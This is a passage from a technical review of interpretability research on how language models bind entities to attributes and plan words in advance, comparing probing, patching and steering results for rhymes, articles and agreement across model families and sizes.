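| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Parameter count explains these scores poorly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did much better than Gemma 3 27B, and instruction training more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score in the harder condition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 95% right in the easier condition, which was high enough to look for the first two lookbacks in it, but Prakash and colleagues did not look. Their results therefore give no reason to think that models below 14 billion parameters lack the mechanism.

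*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) provides some direct evidence from smaller models on a related task, in which an entity's pairing changes partway through the text. It identifies one group of attention heads that mainly carries pointers and another that mainly retrieves the answer, in both a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the first group did not show the same role. The smaller model may use a different mechanism, or it may route its pointers through other heads.

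A lookback lets a model postpone work until the question appears. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models gather the relevant information about an entity at the last token, rather than updating its state step by step as the text describes changes. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen and Pythia models. At a word for one object, a probe could read that object's colours only slightly better than another object's, and this advantage almost disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The models seem to retrieve the pairing of object and colour from its source when a question requires it.

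### Current-entity and prior-entity slots

However, models do carry some information forward from one entity to the next. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters. Each description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits. At each full stop, they tried to read the trait of every character described so far.

An ordinary probe would assume that the model always represents a trait such as bravery by the same direction. Bogdan and Lindsey instead trained several classifiers together, with a routing weight that selects among them. For character e at position t, the predicted probabilities are:

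p(e, t) = softmax(Σ_k α_k(e, t) · W_k h_t)

Here h_t is the activation, W_k is the k-th classifier, and α_k is its routing weight. One classifier came to specialise in the character being described and another in the one described just before. The researchers call the two representations the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The classifiers' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model represents "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" along largely separate directions. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well, but it did poorly on earlier characters, except for the first.

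The model uses the two slots for different purposes. In a list where Alice is tall and the next character, Bob, is cool, the prior-entity slot at Bob's tokens holds information about Alice. When the model was asked who came after Alice, replacing attention information at the following characters' tokens shifted the answer. The slot also helps the model detect conflicts between neighbours. Steering the activation at "cool" as if the previous character had been uncool made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits. This effect worked through the feed-forward layers, and steering the attention keys and values did not produce it.

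When the model was asked directly whether anyone in the list was tall, only the activations at Alice's own tokens affected its answer. Replacing them changed the answer, while replacing those at Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from the activations there. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character.

The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B also has both slots. With two classifiers, the probe's overall accuracy was 44% for this model and 47% for the 32-billion-parameter one. With four classifiers, it was 50% and 56%, because the larger model also has some structure for characters further back. Bogdan and Lindsey did not intervene on the small model, so we don't know whether it uses its prior-entity slot in the same way.

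### Two bindings on one word

Because the model did not use the prior-entity slot for direct questions, Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences where this would matter, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" belongs to two pairs, Alice preparing and Bob consuming, and the natural place to record both is at that word. They used 400 prompts that asked models to complete statements such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Guessing between the two objects would score 50%, and a model that recorded one pair per object and guessed the other would score 75%.

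Qwen3-32B barely exceeded chance. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also made frequent errors, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly. Most models were nearly perfect when each pair had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can record one pair at each name. The difficulty therefore comes from the shared word, not the vocabulary or the number of pairs.

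Proprietary models struggled too, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the split in performance is not between open-weight and proprietary models. Within each family, the more capable model did better. For example, Qwen3-235B outperformed Qwen3-32B, and Opus 4.5 outperformed Sonnet 4.5. This pattern could come from a mechanism that gradually strengthens, or from a new one that works only some of the time.

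Nobody has examined the activations of Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro on these sentences, so the difference is so far evidence of better behaviour, not of a new mechanism. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three explanations. A model might compress "Alice prepares" into one vector and store it at "food" with another for "Bob consumes". It might keep the two pairs in separate slots at that word. Or it might store one pair at "food" and the other at the full stop, in which case no word would hold two bindings.

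Ordinary lookbacks might also be enough. The word "prepares" comes directly after "Alice", so its activation can include her name. A model could match the question to that word, find that it is in the first sentence, and then retrieve the object of the first sentence without having stored either pair at "food". Hidden written reasoning is another possibility for Gemini 3 Pro, as it was in Greenblatt's tests, because first rewriting the sentence as two simpler ones would remove the problem.

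Researchers could distinguish these explanations using an open-weight model that passes the test. They could replace the activation at "food" alone with the one from a sentence in which Alice and Bob have swapped verbs. If the model stores both pairs at "food", this should change the answers about both people. If it uses ordinary lookbacks, both answers should stay the same, but replacing the activations at the two verbs should change them.

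## How a word planned in advance shapes the words before it

To write a rhyme, a model may need to represent a word it has not yet written, whereas when it retrieves which colour belongs to which shape, both words are already in the text. A language model outputs one token at a time, so it could write most of a line without regard to the ending and find a rhyme only at the last word, which researchers call improvisation. It could also choose the last word early and write a line that leads up to it, which they call planning. The finished line may look the same either way.

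### Why a predictable word is not always a planned one

Most earlier studies looked for planning by checking whether a probe or similar tool could read a later word from a model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the numbers several places ahead, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence.

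In a less artificial example, researchers gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals the model would name. In Llama 3 8B, the probe did well in every layer but the first, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7.

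To test whether the models used this information, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The text before the animal did not prepare for it either. A typical sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", and many other animals can be small and curious. The patch could also have failed because the model spread its plan over several positions, but the probe's success did not show that the model relied on the information the probe read. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), report a similar gap for rhymes. A probe could predict the rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

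Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. Given a text of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output earlier words that make t fit.

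A representation can meet the first condition without the second. When a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing "is".

Other researchers use slightly different criteria. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts backward planning as successful if the words in between make the planned word more likely. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, look for a feature that promotes the later word, then suppress that feature. They count it as part of a plan if suppressing it changes the next word and at least one word after that, and makes the later word disappear. This test is easier to automate,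 but it does not check whether the original words led up to the planned one.

### The "rabbit" couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model does not plan. They expected one path to promote words that rhyme with "grab it" and another to promote words that suit the carrot, with the two meeting at the last word.

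Important parts of the circuit for "rabbit" are at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Features at "it" that represent the rhyming sound activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These activate features at the end of the second line that make "rabbit" the next word.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They did this at one token position at a time and measured the probability of a different last word. The probability changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is strong evidence of planning, because the last word depended on what the model represented at one token several words earlier. However, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that the published account gives no steering strengths, which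 makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit behind the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced the comparison with a phrase that suited its other candidate, "habit". Nainani and colleagues give the new ending as "a powerful habit".

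Lindsey and colleagues repeated their interventions and had the model regenerate the entire second line 500 times for each one. The model restructured the whole line to reach the new ending. In another poem, about moonlight, the second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature active, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the "rabbit" feature active, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. The meadow and the path are both new, and each leads up to the word that follows.

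In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If the features only introduced a topic, "green" could have appeared anywhere in the line. It appeared at the end even though it broke the rhyme, which suggests that the model treats a word represented at the line break as the line's ending. The features represent meaning as well as a particular word, since one of the published successes with "rabbit" is a line that ends in "hare".

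The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan, or their transcoder lacked features for some of the planned words.

The couplet gave a less clear result in Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable Anthropic model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and took the difference,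 Δ. They then steered the original activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was at least 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". In the main example, the new line ended in "a ferocious mouse" and was otherwise unchanged, so the experiment gives more evidence of forward planning than of backward planning.

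Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku but had no effect in Opus 4.6. The more capable model may hold its plan in a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or the rebuilt activation may have been too inaccurate.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The "rabbit" result comes from a model of unknown size, and very small models often cannot rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore gave simpler tasks to five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

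In the main task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate at least the first sound of the noun. This is the shortest case of planning under the definition, because only one word comes before the planned one. The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article, the share of cases requiring that article in which the model chose it.

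All five models had recall above 0.8 for "a". Results differed sharply with model size for "an" and for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" before a number. For example, if there were five dogs and four left, the model should write "there is 1".

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Features for the planned noun, in "an" cases | Choosing "is" before "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero, as they always write "a" | Very few active | Fail |
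| 4B | Intermediate | Many when right, far fewer when wrong | Just below chance |
| 8B | Higher, but below 0.8 | Many when right, far fewer when wrong | Perfect |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many whether right or wrong | Perfect |

A small model can produce the right answer when it reaches that word, even if it failed to use the answer to choose the word before. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models usually named the expected noun. In the counting task, the small models gave the right number almost every time even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". After a wrong verb, the 14-billion-parameter model instead often changed the number to agree with the verb, and so got the sum wrong.

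In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the financial-records sentence, features for accounting and accountants are active at "is". They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc" and others that promote "an". Like the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the accountant features represent the word in general and are not specific to planning.

To test these circuits on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features automatically. They chose features that were active at the last word of the prompt and related to the planned noun. A feature counted as related if it directly promoted the noun or its beginning, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

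They then set these features to zero in cases the models had got right and multiplied them by five in cases the models had got wrong. Removing the features made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect on the choice of "a". This makes sense if "a" is the models' default and only "an" requires information about the coming noun. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not improve the results.

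Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have a weak version of the 14-billion-parameter model's mechanism. The connection from the noun to the article exists, but the features for the noun are often not active enough to overcome the default. Hanna and Ameisen, who call these circuits nascent, did not test whether the connections are also weaker than in the largest model.

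In the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the features themselves are mostly inactive. These models might not represent the noun early enough, or the transcoders might have missed the representation. Jacopin warns that differences in transcoder quality can distort any comparison between model sizes. But the failure to write "an" does not depend on transcoders, so the difference in behaviour is real.

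### Ruling out a direct effect on the article

The "accountant" features could raise the score of "an" without any backward planning. Each feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and the model scores each word by comparing the final residual stream with that word's output vector. If the vectors added by the "accountant" features happened to point in a similar direction to the output vector for "an", they would directly make "an" more likely. The model would then need only a general mechanism that promotes both "a" and "an" where an article belongs.

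Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features as before while holding all other features at their original values. The planning features could still affect the scores directly but could no longer activate the features that promote "an". Setting them to zero now did less harm, and amplifying them worsened the results as often as it improved them. Most of the benefit must therefore pass through other features, which is consistent with the circuit.

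Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single expression that spans two words, so that nothing comes before the planned item. This explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb has to agree with the number after it. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features in that task too, mostly for the number 1, and changing them had similar effects.

### Languages, training and a smaller model

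The mechanism does not extend to every kind of agreement. When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, none reached a recall above 0.6 for "la". Changing the planning features had little effect, probably because few were active. Those that Hanna and Ameisen did find often represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

The results were better in Chinese, a language in which the Qwen models are strong. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread", and the noun determines which measure word is right. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences and swapped the planning features between them, for example replacing bird features with painting features. The share of swaps that produced the expected measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. When they blocked indirect effects, that share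 fell by about half. A larger part of the effect may therefore be direct in Chinese, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are too few for a precise estimate.

Whether a model plans depends on its training as well as its size. The main experiments used instruction-trained models. The base models, which had only been pretrained, did slightly better on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, but none reached high recall on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary pretraining text, while the counting task resembles the mathematics in later training. The size at which a model begins to plan therefore depends on the task and the training, so 14 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

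Nainani and colleagues report planning, by their own definition, even in the instruction-tuned version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In one programming problem, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. It writes a comma after the list's name, then an instruction that contains "1". When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote "1".

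This looks like backward planning, because the comma is needed only if a sorting instruction follows. But the earliest of these features was in the model's first layer, at the word "sorted", where the model had done very little computation, so suppressing it may have disrupted the representation of "sorted" rather than a plan to write "1". Still, the example shows that results from one small model on one task cannot rule out planning in small models generally.

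### Rhymes without preparation

The "rabbit" couplet required looking ahead over most of a line, much further than the one word needed to choose an article. To test whether the Qwen-3 models could do this too, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 write 985 opening lines of couplets, so that the models could not recall the rhyme from a published poem. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a perfect rhyme. The smaller models did worse, although those with at least 8 billion parameters matched the vowel more than 70% of the time.

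The circuits behind these rhymes differ from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 14-billion model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. They caused attention heads to look back to the end of the first line and copy features for the "-ayed" sound, which then promoted "laid". This mechanism resembles the lookbacks that models use to retrieve facts about characters in a story.

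Interventions support this account. Hanna and Ameisen chose couplets that the models normally rhymed correctly, then suppressed the features for the approaching end of the line. Rhyming accuracy fell below 20% in all models larger than 0.6 billion parameters. When they amplified the same features near the start of the line, these models produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming substantially.

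To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strongly activated those for the rhyme of another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time, and they count it as forward planning. However, the features may describe the sound of a word already written, and the model may only be keeping track of what to rhyme with. If so, the test does not show that it has chosen a word in advance.

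The test for backward planning gave a clearer result. Steering the model towards a new rhyme also changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models it changed those words more than random sampling did. If these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the changed line should be easier to finish with that rhyme than the original line. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. Without steering, it completed the changed line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

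The words in between had therefore changed without leading up to the new ending. Nainani and colleagues' definition requires only that those words change, so it could wrongly count this as preparation. The results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did slightly favour backward planning, which Hanna and Ameisen think is difficult for a model to learn.

The comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku is imperfect because Lindsey and colleagues injected a particular word, while Hanna and Ameisen injected a sound. The earlier words in a line ending in "rabbit" must fit that word, whereas many different lines can end in a word that rhymes with "stayed". Planning only a rhyming sound may therefore do little to constrain the earlier words.

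### Steering towards a word in ordinary prose

Features for particular upcoming words occur in the Qwen-3 models, but only in a small minority of couplets. In some of the 14-billion-parameter model's circuits, a feature for "night" was active before the model had finished writing "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features could make a model prepare for a word in text where it probably had no plan of its own.

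For each model, the researchers took the ten words with the most features of this kind. They activated the features at three, five or seven times their original strength while the model continued fragments of simple children's stories. A continuation was successful if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point, and had earlier words adapted to suit it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, judged coherence and agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample. The researchers judged the adaptation themselves, on 100 examples per model.

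In one story, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" features active, the girl instead "saw a cat in the night". Features for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases, the model wrote a phrase that leads naturally to the word rather than just inserting it.

Larger models produced the steered word more often. When the result was coherent, they also adapted the earlier words more often. Coherence did not improve with size, and even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three requirements in only 10% of cases. Stronger steering sometimes forced the word into places where it made no sense. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features promote short phrases ending in the word, which would mean planning over two or three words at most, but they describe their uncertainty as "rather high".

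The 10% is not directly comparable with the 70% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues counted every line that ended in the injected word, without requiring the line to be coherent or its earlier words to prepare for the ending. A fair comparison would apply all three requirements to both models, using the same poems and injecting a particular word at the line break.

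## Where rhyme plans are held, and whether small models have them

Claude 3.5 Haiku holds its planned rhyme at the line break, whereas the Qwen-3 models mostly look back to the end of the first line when they need a rhyme. An intervention at the last word of that line can therefore change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing. A line break has no sound, so if an intervention there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information to that position. Much of the disagreement over whether small models plan rhymes comes from treating these two results as equivalent.

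### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

*What's the plan?* makes the widest comparison so far, covering 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its method needs no transcoder. The researchers took ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and collected 105 first lines of couplets for each. They used 85 lines from each group to calculate steering vectors between pairs of rhymes, then multiplied the vectors by 1.5. They added a vector at a single token of a held-out first line, either its last word or the line break, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used whichever layer and position worked best.

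Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were weak at rhyming. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

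A regeneration test checked whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. The first line and the last word of the second line were deleted, and the model completed what was left. If it finishes "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must favour that rhyme, because the first line is gone. Chance was estimated from how often other rhymes came up. All the models produced the expected rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

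A shared topic could produce part of this effect, since a first line ending in "night" and the line after it are often both about darkness. The steered lines largely rule out this explanation, because their first lines belong to a different rhyme. But the test removes only one word, so the preparation may start no earlier than a short phrase such as "in a golden".

The researchers conclude that implicit planning, meaning planning in activations, is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. That conclusion depends on counting the last word of the line as a place where a model can hold a plan. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, both base and instruction-trained.

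Jacopin repeated the steering on three of the models and found that it lowered Llama 3.2 3B's rhyming rate from 60% to 30% but could raise Gemma 2 2B's. This doesn't refute the original finding, because Jacopin steered four-fifths of the way up each model, and steering at the last word works mainly in lower layers. It is still a reason not to rank models by how strongly they respond to the same multiplier.

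The researchers found a similar effect when models answered questions with a noun. For example, steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the end of a question made it write "an" less often and "a" more often. Steering worked in all 23 models, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested always wrote "a". The prompts may explain the difference, because the question task began with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

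The steering vector might also have encoded the article rather than the noun. A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B provides evidence against this for a related choice, between "is" and "are". The model had to say how many keys are left after four of seven are lost. Steering towards questions whose answer is 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This example was favourable, since the number changed only 9% of the time across all the test questions with the answer 3.

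### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

In the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B, the same researchers traced how the rhyme gets from the line break into the second line. In the couplet about the brick house, the model favoured "every trick" after "enduring". Steering the line break towards "-ain" made it favour "sun and rain". Let D be the logit of the first word of the steered ending minus that of the original ending. The researchers then ran the model without steering, but gave two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, the outputs they had produced under steering. The share of the effect that these heads account for is:

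(D with patched heads − D unsteered) / (D steered − D unsteered)

D was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads patched, so patching the two heads recovered 89% of the steering effect. In three other couplets, it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. These four cases are not a random sample, because the researchers looked at points where steering had greatly changed the model's predictions.

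At every token of the second line, the two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break. They influence the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line, and feed-forward layers 30 to 39 then turn the rhyme into particular words. So in Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme comes from the line break as well as the last word of the first line.

Gemma 3 27B also uses both sources. The model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well when the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word alone. Performance collapsed when they blocked both, so the model can get the rhyme from either position.

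These models seem to keep mostly a sound at the line break. In the published test, which used a single prompt, the researchers tried to steer them towards either "light" or "night" after a first line ending in "tight". This shifted the chosen word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme groups did. The researchers suggest that planning a specific word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, may emerge only in larger models.

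### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui compared what models encode at the line break with what they use. For each of 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, they trained two probes to predict the second line's rhyme word, one from activations at the line break and the other from activations at the first word of the second line. If the information were spread through the text, the two probes should do about equally well.

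The gap in accuracy between the probes grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was not clearly different from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because each is the largest found in any layer. In ordinary prose, by contrast, a probe could not predict a word eight tokens ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme, any better than word frequencies could.

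Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They wrote pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the "fright" line, replaced an activation with one from the "fear" line, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of replacing the activations in all layers at one position.

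| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
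| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Patching its 62 layers one at a time showed where the information moves. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did not. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word fell sharply and the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, after which changing the last word makes little difference. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word remained effective and patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer, although a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

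Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. The three strongest direct at least 95% of their attention from the line break to the rhyme word. To isolate this route, the researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the activation at its last word replaced, saved the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an ordinary run of the same prompt. The model then produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the line break's whole activation in the best layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads, or with feed-forward layers at the line break, produced it 0% of the time.

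All these patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs range from 40% to 90%. A separate steering experiment with ten rhyme groups and far more prompts showed the same handoff in Gemma-3-27B and none in the other two large models, so the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other two is better supported than the exact percentage.

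The prompts also included the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that" after the line about fright. The patching experiment therefore shows that the line break controls the rhyme once the second line has begun, but it cannot show that a plan shaped those opening words. Ma and Rui also did not test whether the remaining words led up to the new rhyme.

### Models with less than 3 billion parameters

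Two studies by Jacopin looked for the line-break plan in smaller models. The first, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), originally reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have a planning site like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. In a four-line poem, suppressing features for one rhyme and activating a feature for "around" raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46% in Gemma 2 2B, but only at the token directly before the rhyme word, where the model has nothing left to plan. A July 2026 revision corrected the claim and stated that the line break has no effect in these models.

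Jacopin's September study directly tested whether Gemma 2 2B holds its rhyme plan at the line break. Replacing the line break's activation in every layer with one from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so any effect is very small. The original and replacement activations did differ, which means the model records something about the previous word at the line break but doesn't use it for the rhyme.

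Steering with features for "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 2B begin the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's ending did not shift to the new rhyme group. Any study that counts a line as successful because it contains the injected word could mistake this for planning.

In the earlier study, Jacopin also compared rhyming with factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B by measuring which attention heads changed most when an intervention altered a rhyme or the subject of a factual statement. Five heads, all in layers 5 to 11, recurred across the rhyme prompts. None of them was among the ten most important heads for facts, which are mostly in later layers. This suggests that rhyming and factual recall use separate circuits, but there were only four rhyme prompts, and the leading head for one of them was also the leading head for facts. *What's the plan?* also found that the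 heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions.

Jacopin also proposes that a model needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme until the output. Candidate rhymes appear in the middle layers of the 16-layer Llama and then fade, but persist in the 26-layer Gemma. The two models differ in much more than depth, so this is only a hypothesis. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers but no line-break plan, so depth alone does not produce one.

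Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B, which ended its line with "a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model improvised the rhyme. The same model sometimes planned when solving short Python problems. The researchers could classify 24 of 60 that it solved, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

In one of the planning cases, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, whose formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Features for the later "2" were already active when the model wrote the opening bracket. Suppressing them made the model write a faulty recursive solution instead of the formula. As in the sorting problem, the earliest of these features was in the first layer, here at the word "find" in the instructions, so the same doubt applies.

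The base version of the model solved all 11 problems in the improvised group but only 7 of the 13 in the planned group. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the right "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues therefore think that instruction training improves the choice between plans rather than creating planning. Both groups are small, and the problems in the planned group may be harder.

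### Which disagreements are about definitions

| Study | What counts as a positive result | Task | Position tested | Models | Smallest positive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Last word and earlier words both change | Couplets | Line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Size unpublished |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for a noun change the article before it | "A" or "an" | Word before the article | Qwen-3, 0.6–14B | 4B weakly, 14B reliably |
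| Hanna and Ameisen | New rhyme, in a line that leads up to it | Couplets | End of first line | Qwen-3, 0.6–14B | None (new rhyme alone: 8B) |
| *What's the plan?* | New rhyme, in a line that leads up to it | Couplets | Last word of first line | 23 models, 1–32B | 1B |
| *What's the plan?* | New rhyme | Couplets | Line break | 23 models, 1–32B | 9B (Gemma 2) |
| *What's the plan?* | Article changes to suit a new answer | Questions | End of question | 23 models, 1–32B | 1B |
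| Ma and Rui | New rhyme | Couplets | Line break | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3, 0.6–70B | 27B (Gemma-3) |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature changes the next words and removes the later one | Python problems | Wherever the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | 2B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Same | One couplet | Wherever the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | None |
| Jacopin, April | New rhyme word | Four-line poems | Token before the rhyme word | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 1B, but too late to be planning |
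| Jacopin, September | New rhyme | Four-line poems | Line break | Four models, 0.6–2.6B | None |

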